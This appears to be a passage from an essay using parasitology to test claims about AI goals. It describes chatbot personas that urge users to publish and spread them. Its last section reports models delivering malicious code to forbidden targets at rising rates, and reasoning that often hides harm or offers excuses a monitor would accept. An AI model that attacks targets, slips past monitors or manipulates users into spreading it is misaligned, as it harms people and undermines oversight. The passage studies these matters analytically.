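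On the other side, List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, defends treating some AI systems as agents. List starts from Dennett's test of whether the intentional stance, which treats a system as having beliefs and goals, predicts its behaviour well. Many people think this test makes agency a matter of interpretation, so List asks instead whether we have good explanatory reasons to see the system as an agent. A computer can meet this standard even though its parts are mindless, because people also consist of mindless cells. In economics, history and law, we explain human behaviour by what people want, and List sees no reason to apply a different standard to machines.

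That argument supports using goals where they explain something, but leaves open how often they do. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) argue that AI systems' abilities may justify describing them "as if" they had goals, but claims that they truly intend or understand things need separate evidence for each capacity. Both sides could probably accept this. Freire and colleagues also warn that fluent language gives a strong impression of a mind, even to people who know they are dealing with a machine. That impression could make people overconfident in forecasts based on a chatbot's goals, but it doesn't affect forecasts based on a worm's.

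### Chatbot personas that spread

Some essays apply the language of parasites directly to AI. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Adele Lopez described chatbots that took on mystical personas during long conversations, and users who then spent a lot of time on them. The users posted manifestos, argued for AI rights, and shared text that others could paste into their own chats to bring out a similar persona. Lopez compared the personas to parasites and the users to their hosts.

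If a persona "wants" to spread, it should encourage its user to publish things, and what they publish should bring out the same persona elsewhere. Lopez reported such behaviour, but had seen it before choosing the label, so these observations are not successful predictions.

They are also easy to overinterpret, because outsiders mainly see the conversations that users choose to publish. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 chats produce a mystical persona and that the persona asks for publicity in 10 of them. If half of the users who receive such a request publish their chats, and one in 200 of the others does too, about ten chats become public. About half of those contain a request, compared with 1 per cent of all the chats, so someone who read only the public ones would greatly overestimate how often personas try to spread.

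The same filter could also let a parasite evolve. If a published text brings out personas that ask for publicity, such requests will become more common over time without anyone designing them to. This requires something like heredity: the text's personas would have to resemble the original more closely than personas produced by other mystical writing do. Researchers could test that by pasting published texts and comparable control texts into fresh chats, then having people who don't know which is which judge the resemblance. After several rounds, they could check whether requests for publicity had increased, an approach similar to Hafer-Hahmann's breeding of tapeworms.

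In the reply *Persona Parasitology* (2026), Raymond Douglas asks what the comparison with parasites would predict. Douglas argues that the underlying pattern of ideas and text is what copies itself, and that the persona is more like a symptom. On this view, a persona could be sincere and kind while the pattern that produces it spreads in ways that harm the user. Asking the persona about its intentions would then reveal little about how the pattern spreads, just as examining the single larva in an ant's head would reveal little about how lancet flukes spread.

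Parasitology also suggests a prediction about harm. A parasite that needs an active host usually spreads less if it makes the host very ill. Patterns that spread through a user's posts should therefore tend to leave the user well enough to keep posting and persuading others. Patterns that spread in other ways, such as through the text used to train new models, would depend less on the user staying well. Testing this would require records of how users fared, including those who never posted, sorted by how the text reached them.

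The rival explanation involves no selection on personas. A chatbot that has learned to please people may develop whatever theme a user responds to, and people who enjoy mystical conversations may like to share them. Mallen and Shlegeris do take cultural selection seriously where many copies of an AI share a memory that each can read and write, because the notes that get copied will shape later behaviour. But they call current discussion of such processes in advanced AI quite speculative.

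### Asking the system, or looking inside it

Many AI systems can state a goal and write out their reasoning before they act, and they may also represent the goal internally. Researchers can therefore check an attributed goal against evidence that doesn't exist for parasites. A lancet fluke can't state a goal, and its nervous system presumably contains nothing that represents a sheep.

A model's written reasoning sometimes improves a forecast of what it will do. Neither GPT-5.5 nor Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to deliver malicious code to a forbidden target in any of the 100 scenarios, but they gave different reasons for holding back. Opus 5.5 mainly said that an attack would be harmful or outside the limits, while GPT-5.5 mainly cited practical obstacles. This suggests that GPT-5.5 would attack more often if attacking were easier. Järviniemi and colleagues draw the same conclusion about all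 the models that cited obstacles. They think it may partly explain why the attack rate rose from 0 per cent for GPT-5.5 to 7 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, which are more capable models.

Direct questions were less reliable. Someone who had asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer, and heard that an attack would harm a real person, would have wrongly expected it to stop. A model's written reasoning can also mislead. Depending on the model, 11 to 57 per cent of the samples in which it attacked contained any explicit thought about harm to real people or systems. A monitor that looked for models considering the harm and attacking anyway would have missed the rest. A monitor may also accept a plausible excuse in the reasoning, such as that the target is simulated.

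Looking inside a system avoids relying on what it says but has its own difficulties. Rajcic and Søgaard describe work by Xu and Rivera, who trained a classifier to recognise goal-directed models from their internal activity. They labelled the training examples by assuming that models are more goal-directed if they received feedback only rarely during training. If that assumption is wrong, the classifier may have learned to recognise something else. It also can't easily distinguish a goal from a slightly more specific version of it, such as winning a match from winning it by a wide margin.

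Biologists made forecasts about malaria and *Xenos* that came true, then found reasons to doubt the explanation. Researchers can look for such reasons early in AI systems, because they can run the same model through the same situation hundreds of times and change one sentence. For the coin-game agent, they could move the coin and compare the network's internal activity with what the agent does. If the activity follows the coin while the agent runs to the end of the level, the network represents the coin but doesn't act on it, so the representation would be a poor guide to where the agent will go.
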